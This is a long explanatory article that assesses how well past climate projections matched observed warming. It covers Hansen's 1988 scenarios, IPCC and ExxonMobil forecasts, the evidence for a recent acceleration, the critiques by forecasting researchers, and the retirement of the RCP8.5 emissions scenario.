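Four more projections passed the second test than the first, but the average skill score did not rise. One reason is that uncertainty about the real forcing widens the range of results that count as a match in the second test. The other is that removing the forcing errors improved some scores and lowered others. The high projections by Hansen and the IPCC scored better because they had assumed too much forcing. Several forecasts from the early 1970s scored worse because their forcing errors had offset another mistake.

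Those early modellers counted only carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. They also ignored the delay in surface warming caused by the oceans, which made their modelled climate respond too strongly. These errors offset each other most clearly in J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which had nearly perfect temperatures but one of the worst scores for the response. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the scoring study, concedes in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that even Sawyer's accuracy on both tests was partly luck. He also explains that the worst early projection, by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider in 1971, left out some physical processes. Schneider pointed this out in 1975 and published a much better projection with Starley Thompson in 1981.

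The 17 projections were also not all separate forecasts, because three are Hansen's 1988 scenarios, which assumed different emissions and could not all come true. Without his two extreme scenarios, 10 of 15 projections pass the first test and 13 of 15 pass the second, so the conclusion hardly changes. But even these 15 came from a small community of researchers who read one another's work. The error margins are also wide for the shortest periods. For example, the IPCC's 2001 projection could have a skill anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98 on the first test.

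### Hansen's forecast of 1988

James Hansen of NASA published the most famous of these projections in 1988, the year he testified about global warming to the US Senate. He gave three scenarios. Scenario A assumed fast-growing emissions, which he said must eventually prove too high, and Scenario C assumed cuts more drastic than most people imagined. He called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

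Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, a family of gases that includes the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Dividing the first error by the second leaves the error in the climate's response:

1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21

Hansen's model therefore warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing, which agrees with its skill score of 0.79. This excess is within the uncertainty, so the projection passes the second test. Part of the excess may arise because the model results are air temperatures everywhere, whereas the observed record uses water temperatures at sea. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this difference makes modelled trends look about 7% too fast. Correcting for this would reduce Hansen's excess to about 13%.

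The overshoot has also shrunk since 2017. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives trends since 1984 of 0.35°C per decade for Scenario A, 0.29°C for B and 0.15°C for C, compared with 0.23°C observed. On these figures, Scenario B was about 26% too warm, before any correction for its forcing.

### Is the correction an excuse?

In a comment under Schmidt's post, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of climate modellers, wrote that the new results confirmed what had long been obvious, that "the Hansen forecasts ran hot". As he had first done in 2008, he argued that it would be unfair to blame Hansen for getting energy use, policy or inventions wrong, since nobody can predict them. But he said that the scenario closest to what happened could fairly be compared with real temperatures, and that it had projected too much warming.

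This procedure is reasonable when one of the scenarios is close to reality, but none of Hansen's was. Real forcing grew more slowly than in Scenario B and faster than in Scenario C, where forcing hardly rises after 2000. Judging Hansen by Scenario B alone therefore mixes his error about the climate with his error about methane and refrigerants. Another commenter compared him to a doctor who tells patients their cancer risk at one pack of cigarettes a day and at two, and who isn't wrong if a patient smokes one and a half.

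Whether the correction is fair depends on what someone wants to know. A government deciding in 1988 whether to cut emissions needed to know how much warming a given amount of pollution would cause, and Hansen was about right on that. An engineer designing a sea wall for 2017 needed to know the actual temperature, and Hansen's forecast overstated the warming by 54%. People who cite the record in favour of climate scientists should say whether they mean that the scientists understood how the climate responds or that they predicted how hot it would get. The record supports the first claim better.

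The correction lowered the scores of Mitchell, Broecker and others who had looked very accurate, so it does not only rescue failed forecasts. But it leaves room for judgement. Estimates of the real forcing depend heavily on aerosols, which are hard to measure. The method also assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, and Schmidt says it doesn't work well for Scenario C, where forcing levels off. Schmidt also works at the NASA institute where Hansen built the model. However, critics can repeat the work with other choices, because he and his co-authors published their data and code. This would be impossible if Hansen hadn't written down his assumptions as numbers.

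Pielke also argued that the IPCC's successive forecasts could not all have been right, because they disagreed with one another. Different forecasts can all be consistent with the same observations if their error margins are wide enough, but then consistency is only weak evidence that a forecast was accurate.

### The IPCC and an oil company

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC gave a best estimate of about 1.1°C of warming between 1990 and 2030, which implies roughly 0.55°C by 2010. In a 2012 paper, David Frame and Dáithí Stone found that the world had warmed by 0.35 to 0.39°C by then, so the IPCC's estimate was between 41% and 57% too high. The Conversation still reported the result as a success for the forecast, which had come close despite unforeseen events such as the Soviet collapse, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo and the rise of China. Penny Whetton, a lead author of a later IPCC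 report, attributed the gap to natural fluctuations.

Calling the IPCC's 1990 prediction accurate is generous but not unreasonable. The world clearly warmed, and a critic who had expected no warming would have been further off. Hausfather and colleagues later found that the IPCC's assumed forcing had grown 55% too fast. Correcting that error raises the projection's skill score from 0.63 to 0.86. Frame and Stone said that nobody could be certain the prediction was accurate for the right reasons.

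The IPCC's forecast of 1.1°C of warming from 1990 to 2030 looks more accurate now than it did in 2012. The trend line in Hausfather's October 2026 analysis shows about 0.40°C of warming from 1990 to 2012 and another 0.45°C from 2012 to 2025. Steady warming at the forecast rate would have reached 0.96°C by 2025, so the forecast is now about 13% too high. The IPCC may not deserve full credit for the improvement, because its forecast assumed too much forcing.

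Some of the best forecasts came from scientists at the oil company ExxonMobil. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, applied both tests to projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of the projections matched later warming. On average, they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade and had a skill score of 0.72, compared with 0.38 to 0.66 for Hansen's three scenarios. Exxon had no reason to exaggerate the danger, so it is hard to explain these projections as alarmism. They add less evidence about the climate itself, because the company's scientists used the same physics as everyone else and sometimes reported other people's models. Meanwhile, the company publicly cast doubt on conclusions its own scientists had reached.

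### Are the hottest years outside the models' range?

Hausfather and colleagues stopped their scoring at 2017, and the years since 2023 have been much hotter. In *State of the climate* (2026), Hausfather expects 2026 to end about 1.52°C above pre-industrial levels, gives it a 67% chance of beating the 2024 record, and projects about 1.7°C for 2027. In *The first month above 2C* (2026), he reported that November 2026 had reached 2.05°C in ERA5, a European temperature dataset. No earlier month in that dataset, which begins in 1940, had been above 1.77°C.

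A single month or year is a poor test of a climate model. El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific, raises global temperatures for about a year, and models simulate these events at random dates. The El Niño of 2026 is probably the strongest on record. November was 0.59°C above the long-term trend, compared with about 0.35 to 0.45°C in the peak months of earlier big El Niños. Other datasets may put November slightly below 2°C, since they sometimes differ from ERA5 by up to 0.1°C.

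Trends over several decades are a better test. In December 2025 Hausfather compared observed trends with those from three generations of models in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run the same experiments. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reproduces his results.

| Models | Run in about | Warming since 1970 | Warming in recent years |
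|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | Almost exactly right | Too slow; the observed trend since about 2003 is above the models' range |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | About 10% too fast, but observations are well within the range | Too slow; the observed trend over the past 18 years is above the range |
| CMIP6, all models | 2020 | About 23% too fast | Close to the observed trend since the mid-2000s |
| CMIP6, without the "hot" models | 2020 | Similar to CMIP5 | Somewhat slow, but observations are within the range |

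Recent temperatures are therefore within the range of the newest models but above the range of the older ones. Each range covers the middle 90% of model runs, so a result just outside it is surprising but not impossible.

The good match since 1970 is weaker evidence than it appears, because modellers already knew about most of this warming when they developed and tuned their models. Lewis (2023), who thinks that mainstream scientists overestimate the climate's sensitivity, made this point. For CMIP6, only the last few years are a genuine forecast. The objection doesn't affect the 17 older projections, because Hausfather and colleagues scored those only on years after publication. But it does mean the right-hand column of the table deserves more weight than the one beside it. In the years that the CMIP3 and CMIP5 modellers could not have known about, the world has recently warmed faster than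 most of their models projected.

Leaving out the hot models creates a similar problem. Hausfather kept only models whose transient climate response was between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the range that the IPCC considers likely. The IPCC based that range partly on past warming, so the remaining models were bound to match past warming fairly well. Their match with the most recent trends is more informative.

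### Has warming accelerated?

Hausfather estimates that the world warmed by 0.18°C per decade from 1970 to 2012 and by 0.35°C per decade from 2012 to 2025. A plausible physical cause is that countries have cut the aerosol pollution that was offsetting some of the warming. But it is hard to show that the acceleration is more than chance.

To make the change easier to see, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun had affected each month's temperature and subtracted these effects. They then tested whether the slope of the remaining trend had changed. They found with more than 98% confidence that it had changed in all five datasets, and they dated the change to 2013 or 2014. Without the subtraction, the evidence fell short of the usual 95% standard.

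The result depends heavily on how well the subtraction works. Foster and Rahmstorf admit that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in their adjusted data. In *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026), the climate scientist Nathan Lenssen called their methods generally sound but noted that their tests treat the adjustment as exact. The true confidence is therefore probably lower than 98%. When Hausfather ran the same test on unadjusted data through 2025, he got a p-value of 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. This means that a world warming at a constant rate would show an apparent change at least that large about 6% of the time.

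Statistical analyses can easily find a false acceleration in warming. Hausfather criticised a 2026 paper by Jin and Pu, which reported that the warming rate had doubled. They tried every year from 1980 to 2015 as the dividing point, chose the one that gave the greatest contrast in warming rates, and fitted separate trend lines before and after it without requiring the lines to meet. To measure how often this method finds a false acceleration, Hausfather created 5,000 artificial temperature records with a constant warming rate and realistic noise. The method found a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of them.

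Warming appeared to slow between 1998 and 2012, and climate skeptics took this "hiatus" as proof that the models exaggerated warming. Most of the slowdown disappeared after scientists corrected for the switch from ships to buoys in measuring ocean temperature, and after natural variation reversed. The gap between observations and the CMIP5 models over the past 15 years is larger than it was in 2012, but now the models show too little warming. Hausfather thinks some of this gap will probably disappear too. He attributes part of the recent warming of 0.4°C per decade to natural variation, and estimates that people have caused closer to 0.3°C per decade.

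An acceleration would not by itself show that the models were wrong. Lenssen found that warming also accelerates in the screened CMIP6 models, from an average of 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025. Foster and Rahmstorf say the observations fall within the models' range. On the evidence so far, warming has very probably accelerated, by roughly as much as the newest models projected and by more than the older ones did.

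### Were the models too cautious?

Satellites provide another measure of warming besides surface temperature, the Earth's *energy imbalance*, which is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. Any surplus warms the oceans, land and air and melts ice. Hausfather reports that the imbalance rose from around 0.5 W/m² in the 2000s to around 1.25 W/m² over the past decade. According to the earth science magazine Eos, Mauritsen and colleagues (2025) found that it had grown to almost double what climate models had predicted. They suspect that the models misrepresent either aerosols or the pattern of sea surface temperatures.

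This is a clearer miss than anything in the temperature record, and scientists are still working out what it means for future warming. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer et al., 2026) uses the discrepancy to re-estimate the transient climate response. Models that respond strongly to carbon dioxide also tend to show certain trends in the Earth's reflected sunlight and emitted heat. The paper uses this relationship to infer the response from the trends satellites have measured since 2001. It makes a separate estimate from surface temperatures after filtering out natural variation. Combined, the two estimates give a response of 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's range of 1.2 to 2.4°C.

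Gyuleva said in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) that her team now expects 25% more warming for the same emissions, but that the result needs confirmation from other sources. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the filtering but was not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good test of models. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales called the conclusion plausible and added that the steep warming of the last few years would raise such estimates whatever the method.

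If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, some older forecasts were better than their scores suggest. They found that natural variation held temperatures down between 1981 and 2014, which covers most of the period over which Hausfather and colleagues judged Hansen and the first IPCC report. Some of the 21% by which Hansen's model seemed too responsive may then be due to a run of cool years in the Pacific rather than a fault in the model.

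## Why did simple physical models predict the warming?

Forecasters in the early 1970s had crude models and a temperature record that seemed to show cooling, yet most of them were about right for the next few decades. Their success is a reason to trust other experts' warnings if it came from scientists being generally good at foresight, but it is much weaker evidence about other subjects if global temperature is just unusually easy to forecast.

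### From carbon dioxide to temperature

Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of this radiation and emits it again in all directions. When the air holds more of the gas, the radiation that escapes to space comes from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The Earth then loses less energy than it receives from the sun, and it warms until the two balance.

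Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide has a slightly smaller effect than the one before. The gas already absorbs nearly all the radiation at the wavelengths where it absorbs best, so adding more matters mainly at neighbouring wavelengths, where it absorbs weakly. Forcing therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published the usual formula in 1998:

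ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

Here ΔF is the change in forcing in W/m², C₀ is the starting concentration and C is the final concentration. Every doubling adds 5.35 × ln 2 ≈ 3.7 W/m². An extra 100 parts per million (ppm) adds about 1.5 W/m² if the concentration starts at 300 ppm, but only 0.8 W/m² if it starts at 600 ppm.

The next step turns forcing into temperature. A warmer Earth radiates more energy to space, and for some decades the deep ocean also takes up heat that would otherwise warm the surface. Both effects grow roughly in proportion to the warming, which gives a simple rule:

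ΔT = ΔF ÷ (λ + κ)

λ is the extra energy that the Earth sends to space for each degree of warming, and κ is the energy that the deep ocean absorbs for each degree. With round values of 1.25 and 0.8 W/m² per degree, the rule gives a transient climate response of 3.7 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 1.8°C, the middle of the IPCC's likely range. Once the oceans have caught up, κ drops out, and the eventual warming is 3.7 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 3.0°C.

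The air held about 325 ppm of carbon dioxide in 1970 and about 407 ppm in 2017, so:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(407 ÷ 325) ≈ 1.20 W/m²

ΔT = 1.20 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.59°C

Hausfather's trend line shows about 0.9°C of warming over those years, so carbon dioxide alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of it. The calculation leaves out methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and the halocarbons, which added warming, and aerosols, which offset some of it. With the same response, 0.9°C of warming would require total forcing to rise by about 1.9 W/m², so everything other than carbon dioxide would have to contribute a net 0.7 W/m² or so. The calculation also ignores volcanoes, El Niño and the further warming that will come as the oceans continue to warm.

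It is also not a forecast, because nobody in 1970 knew that the CO2 concentration would reach 407 ppm, and scientists have estimated λ and κ partly from the warming that followed. Early forecasters had to work out the size of the response another way.

### How large is the response?

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by a little over 1°C. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated how much water vapour adds to this. They modelled a single column of air representing the whole planet, with radiation and convection carrying heat upwards. When they held the amount of water vapour fixed, a doubling warmed the surface by about 1.3°C. When they held the relative humidity fixed instead, warmer air contained more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and the warming rose to about 2.4°C.

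Their model also showed the stratosphere cooling while the surface warmed, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. Balloon and satellite measurements have since confirmed the pattern the model showed.

Most of the first forecasters took their climate sensitivity from column models like this one or from early three-dimensional models, as Hausfather and colleagues explain, and combined it with a guess about future carbon dioxide. Their forecasts then needed little more than the arithmetic above.

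In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated how much the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Manabe's three-dimensional models gave about 2°C and Hansen's gave about 4°C. The panel widened that range by half a degree at each end, for an estimate of 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. It also warned that the oceans could delay the warming by decades.

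The IPCC repeated the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1990, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, put it back to 1.5°C in 2013 and narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, half its original width. Its best estimate is now 3°C, the same as Charney's four decades earlier.

Forecasters could do well even though the climate sensitivity was uncertain by a factor of three, because under the rule above, warming over a few decades depends less on sensitivity than the eventual warming does. A sensitivity of 1.5°C implies a λ of about 2.5, and a sensitivity of 4.5°C implies about 0.8. If κ is 0.8 in both cases, carbon dioxide would have caused 0.37°C of warming between 1970 and 2017 in the first case and 0.74°C in the second. The threefold range shrinks to a twofold one because ocean heat uptake delays a larger share of the warming when sensitivity is high. Forecasting either figure would have been more accurate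 than forecasting no warming. However, several decades of good forecasts did little to settle how hot the world will eventually get.

### What made temperature easy to forecast

Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and the absorption was the same in 2017 as in 1970. Few forecasters in economics or politics have a law that reliable to work from.

Forecasters could also measure the carbon dioxide causing the warming. Charles David Keeling began measuring it on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and the level rose from 315 ppm in 1959 to about 330 ppm in 1975. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so the total changes slowly even when emissions jump or fall. Errors in forecasting emissions still accumulate over several decades. Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the old projections assumed too much carbon dioxide, some by as much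 as 40 ppm. By the formula above, a forecaster who expected 447 ppm in 2017 instead of 407 would have added about a quarter of a degree to the predicted warming.

Global temperature is also an average, and averaging removes much of the noise. *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011) compared climate model runs with temperatures at six places, including Athens, Khartoum and Manaus. Ten years ahead, the models' errors were 2.7 times as large as those of a forecast that assumed no change. The comparison disadvantages the models, because the runs did not start from observed conditions and so could not track local swings, but it shows how much harder it is to forecast one city's temperature than the planet's.

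Even the global average temperature is noisy from year to year. In 2017, Broecker estimated that carbon dioxide should have caused only about 0.1°C of warming between 1959 and 1975, while the temperature could change by up to 0.3°C from one year to the next. Nobody could have detected the warming amid those swings in 1975, but by 2017 it was about three times as large as they were.

Finally, the temperature rose roughly in proportion to the forcing. This relationship holds as long as forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays cold, and Hausfather and colleagues cite research suggesting that both conditions held during the warming of the twentieth century. A large eruption disrupts the relationship for a few years, and a feedback that strengthened as the world warmed would disrupt it for much longer. The forecasters of 1970 could not rule out such a feedback, but so far this has not happened.

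These are features of the subject rather than of the scientists who studied it, who would probably have done much worse at forecasting wars or oil prices.

### Right for the wrong reasons

If a forecaster in 1970 had known the future level of carbon dioxide, assumed 2.4°C of warming for a doubling and ignored the oceans' delay, they would have calculated 1.20 × 2.4 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 0.78°C of warming by 2017. This is closer to the observed 0.9°C than the 0.59°C that comes from better physics. The errors from leaving out the delay and the other gases offset each other, as they did in the real forecasts of Mitchell and Broecker.

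Hausfather and colleagues found that the economist William Nordhaus was less lucky. His 1977 model also left out the delay, but its forcing was somewhat too high, so the errors didn't cancel and it projected too much warming.

Because two errors cancelled, the early forecasts are less impressive as measurements of the climate's response, but they are still useful. Each error was a few tenths of a degree, and correcting both still leaves substantial warming. Later models that included the oceans and the other gases also did well. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, takes this as a sign that models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The economist Ross McKitrick disputes this, stressing how often the IPCC has overestimated emissions and criticising the regressions that Hausfather and colleagues used (McKitrick 2020). The IPCC did overestimate emissions, but those errors were about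 the economy rather than how the climate responds.

Broecker's forecast had another flaw, which he described in *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*. In 1975 he had combined the effect of carbon dioxide with natural cycles of 80 and 180 years, which Willi Dansgaard had found in an ice core from northern Greenland. The cycles implied that a natural cooling had been offsetting the greenhouse warming and was about to reverse. Rapid warming did begin in 1976–77, but Broecker decided that his success had been "dumb luck" because cores from other parts of Greenland showed no such cycles.

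That judgment undervalues the half of Broecker's forecast that came from carbon dioxide. The geologist Don Easterbrook relied on natural cycles and expected cooling. Skeptical Science found that his forecasts, last updated in December 2008, were off by 0.3 to 0.5°C in 2010, while Broecker's was within 0.2°C after 35 years. One year's temperature is a weak test, but the world has warmed a good deal more since 2010.

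### An audit by forecasting researchers

Some researchers who study forecasting thought there was no good reason to expect climate models to work. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong had helped to develop an audit based on 140 principles of good forecasting, drawn from fields such as economics, business and psychology. In *Global Warming* (2007), they applied it to the chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report that evaluates climate models. After many hours of reading the chapter, each spent about an hour scoring it. They found enough information to judge it against 89 of the principles and concluded that the IPCC had violated 72 of those. The violated principles included keeping methods simple, being conservative when uncertainty is high and keeping forecasts independent of politics.

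Green and Armstrong's central argument was that climate models are expert opinion written as mathematics. They reasoned that if the models contained only the laws of physics, all of them would give the same answer, which they don't. To show that experts' unaided judgement is a poor guide to complex situations, they cited Philip Tetlock's study of 284 political and economic experts, who barely did better than non-experts. They concluded that a forecast of warming was no more credible than a forecast of cooling.

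The premise is partly true. Fildes and Kourentzes, also forecasting researchers, agree that "a major part of the model building is judgmental". But the judgement mostly affects how much warming a model predicts. The models Charney's panel compared all predicted warming, though the amounts differed by a factor of two. Tetlock's experts had nothing like the physics of infrared radiation to constrain their opinions. The audit also measured whether the IPCC followed a procedure, not whether its forecasts were accurate. Sawyer's 1972 forecast would presumably have failed much of the same checklist.

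Gavin Schmidt (2007), in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, criticised Green and Armstrong for apparently not talking to any of the world's climate modelling groups. He said they wrongly believed that modellers fit their models to the temperature record and never test them on new data. Modellers tune mainly to the present-day climate, he wrote, and they had forecast the cooling from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo before it happened. The eruption is a good example because the cooling came within two years, so the forecast could be checked without waiting decades. Schmidt's defence is weaker for the newest models, whose developers had already seen most of the warming.

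### Could "no change" do better?

Green and Armstrong had a stronger case when they demanded that a complicated model beat a simple one. In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (2009), Green, Armstrong and Soon used each year's global temperature since 1850 as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.18°C at 20 years and 0.24°C at 50 years. They thought even a perfect forecast would be hardly more useful to policymakers.

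They then applied the IPCC's projected warming rate of 0.03°C a year to the years from 1851 to 1975. The resulting forecasts had errors more than seven times as large as those of forecasts that assumed no change in temperature. They justified the test by saying that greenhouse gases had grown exponentially in that period too.

But the amount of warming depends on the rate of exponential growth. Carbon dioxide rose by about 0.12% a year from 1850 to 1975 and by about 0.48% a year from 1970 to 2017. For the earlier period, the formulas in this section give roughly 0.4°C of warming from carbon dioxide over 125 years. The rate that Green and colleagues tested gives 3.75°C. They had used the output of a physical model without its input, the growth in carbon dioxide. Green, Soon and Armstrong acknowledged in a later draft, *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change* (2013), that the IPCC had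 never published the forecasts they tested.

For 1992 to 2008, the years after the IPCC made its projection, the results depended on the starting point and the dataset. In one version, the IPCC's errors were 16% smaller than those of a forecast of no change, and in another they were nearly twice as large.

Armstrong also challenged Al Gore to a bet on temperatures from 2008 to 2017. *Nature Unbound IX* (2018), a guest post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, reports that the no-change forecast would have won, with errors 12% smaller on satellite data than a forecast using the IPCC's warming rate. This is weak evidence either way, because the two forecasts differ by an average of only 0.17°C over ten years, less than the temperature can change from one year to the next. Schmidt had dismissed the challenge in advance as a bet on "weather noise". The IPCC's rate was also too high,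 which favored the no-change forecast.

The no-change benchmark has done worse over a longer period. Green and colleagues used it to forecast that every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008, but both 2023 and 2024 were more than 0.6°C warmer.

### Physics and curve-fitting

Fildes and Kourentzes made a fairer comparison. They used several statistical methods and a physical model from the UK Met Office to forecast global temperature, giving each only the data available before the forecast years. The table shows some of their results for ten-year forecasts, and the change that each statistical method predicted between 2007 and 2027.

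| Method | Average error ten years ahead, 1992–2007 | Predicted change, 2007–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.20°C | 0 |
| Continuing the recent trend | 0.09°C | +0.52°C |
| Neural network, past temperatures only | 0.10°C | −0.35°C |
| Neural network, temperatures and carbon dioxide emissions | 0.09°C | +0.35°C |
| Met Office physical model | 0.13°C | none given |

The no-change forecast was the least accurate of these five. The physical model ranked fourth, behind three methods that contained no physics, although it had been the most accurate of all at forecasting one to four years ahead. Fildes and Kourentzes concluded that putting the main emphasis on controlling carbon dioxide was "misguided", a line that Green, Soon and Armstrong quote with approval.

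Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on “Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change”*, pointed out that a model can be mediocre in a ten-year forecasting contest and still be useful over a century, because the initial state of the oceans matters a great deal over one decade, while greenhouse gases dominate over a century. He also doubted the contest's ranking of methods, which rested on 16 overlapping forecasts for a single stretch of history and changed with the period. Over 1948–2007, for example, a forecast of no change beat the trend method at ten years.

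Green, Soon and Armstrong pooled all the forecasts and found that the errors from forecasting no change were 2% smaller than the average for the six other statistical methods. But the pool mixes decades with little warming and decades with a lot, and a forecaster needs to know which kind is coming.

The right-hand column of the table shows why forecasters could not get that knowledge from past accuracy. The two neural networks had almost the same record at ten years, yet one predicted substantial warming and the other a sharp cooling. On Hausfather's trend line, the world warmed by about 0.55°C between 2007 and 2025. Continuing the recent trend came closest, but the same method used in 1970 would have missed the warming altogether. Forecasters could judge when the trend was likely to continue and when it was likely to change only if they had a theory about the cause.

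Carbon dioxide is heading for levels that no thermometer record covers, so Fildes and Kourentzes themselves wrote that a model has to capture a relationship that will still hold in conditions nobody has observed, and that the usual tests on past data are not enough. Schmidt (2024), in *¡AI Caramba!*, made the same argument about machine learning. Systems trained on decades of weather data forecast next week's weather very well because it will mostly resemble something in the data, but the climate of 2100 will not. A system that has never received greenhouse gas levels as an input also cannot respond when they change.

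A physical model can predict further ahead because carbon dioxide will absorb infrared radiation in 2100 just as it does now. But clouds are too small and complicated to calculate directly from physical laws, so modellers approximate them with formulas that they adjust to match today's climate, and those formulas may fail in a much hotter one. Clouds are the main reason the likely range for climate sensitivity is still 1.5°C wide.

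## Which climate forecasts did badly, and why?

The successful forecasts described so far mainly concern the warming that carbon dioxide causes. A claim of climate disaster also depends on how much fuel people burn, how much the warming melts ice and raises the sea, and how many homes, harvests or lives people lose as a result. Forecasts of these other steps range from excellent to badly wrong.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

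Climate modellers take future emissions from scenarios made by researchers who model the energy system, because they cannot calculate those emissions from physics. In 2011 those researchers published four scenarios, called representative concentration pathways, or RCPs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, 8.5 W/m². In that scenario, carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple over the century and coal use grows about fivefold. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that this would cause 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

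The researchers who developed RCP8.5 meant it as a worst case. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather 2019) places it at about the 90th percentile of the "baseline" scenarios of the time, which assume no climate policy. But it was the only one of the four RCPs without climate policy, and its lead developer, Keywan Riahi, described it as a "high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that it was at the high end of the business-as-usual scenarios. Hundreds of later papers dropped the qualification and presented RCP8.5 as what would happen if the world did nothing. Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

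Venmans and Carr (2022) point out that people who plan sea defences, long-term investments or insurance need a single probability distribution for future temperatures. The scenario builders had attached no likelihood to any of the RCPs, so users were tempted to treat the one labelled "business as usual" as the default.

This mistake can greatly inflate estimates of harm. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the successor to RCP8.5 would bring 4.7°C of warming by 2100, while current policies would bring 2.9°C. Economists often assume that losses grow with the square of the warming. On that assumption, treating the worst case as the expected one multiplies the losses by:

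(4.7 ÷ 2.9)² ≈ 2.6

An economist who did this would overstate the expected harm by a factor of 2.6, even with a perfect climate model and a perfect estimate of the damage at each temperature.

### The retirement of RCP8.5

RCP8.5 did not look absurd in 2011. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) reports that carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30% over the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, when their growth slowed. They have since been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. Experts still disagreed widely about emissions over the rest of the century. In 2019 Hausfather reported that energy experts in one survey gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible futures without climate policy, while a study co-written by Nordhaus put the chance of emissions exceeding it at 35%.

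In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the world's climate models stopped including emissions this high in its scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that such levels "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. In their new highest scenario, governments roll back existing policies and the world warms almost 3.5°C by 2100. For the final version, published in September, Hausfather calculates 3.3°C of warming, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4°C.

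Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, found that even the new top scenario's total carbon dioxide from fossil fuels fell by a fifth within months, from 4,349 billion tonnes in the April draft to 3,438 billion in the final version. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and accept that the future may fall outside the range of their scenarios. They also dropped the lowest of the old scenarios, because emissions had not fallen in the 2020s as those scenarios assumed.

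On 16 May, Trump wrote on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had not admitted this or called any emissions scenario wrong, and it does not design the scenarios, as McSweeney and colleagues explain. Retiring an emissions scenario also does not cast doubt on how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes. A year earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that made a more careful criticism, correctly describing it as misleading to present RCP8.5 as a likely outcome.

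### Was the worst case ever possible?

Pielke's criticism is more serious than Trump's. *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* argues that RCP8.5 was implausible from the start, and that scientists now wrongly credit climate policy with averting it. Pielke imagines a father whose son grows from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16. The father projects that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, makes sure he eats and sleeps well, and takes credit for preventing that outcome when he stops growing at six foot two.

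Pielke identifies several bad assumptions in the scenario. Its projected coal use would require about five times the world's proven reserves. It also assumed that industry would turn coal into liquid fuel to replace oil, and that solar panels, which had been getting cheaper for decades, would improve more slowly than before.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster concede in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario was never likely, and that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible. They think the average of the published baseline scenarios, about 3.5°C by 2100, is a fairer guess at where the world was heading. They estimate that current policies lead to about 2.8°C, an improvement of about 0.7°C. Measuring from RCP8.5 would give an improvement of 1.7°C, but the extra 1.0°C comes only from starting too high. They add that some of the baseline scenarios already included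 cheaper clean energy, so the true starting point may have been slightly higher than 3.5°C.

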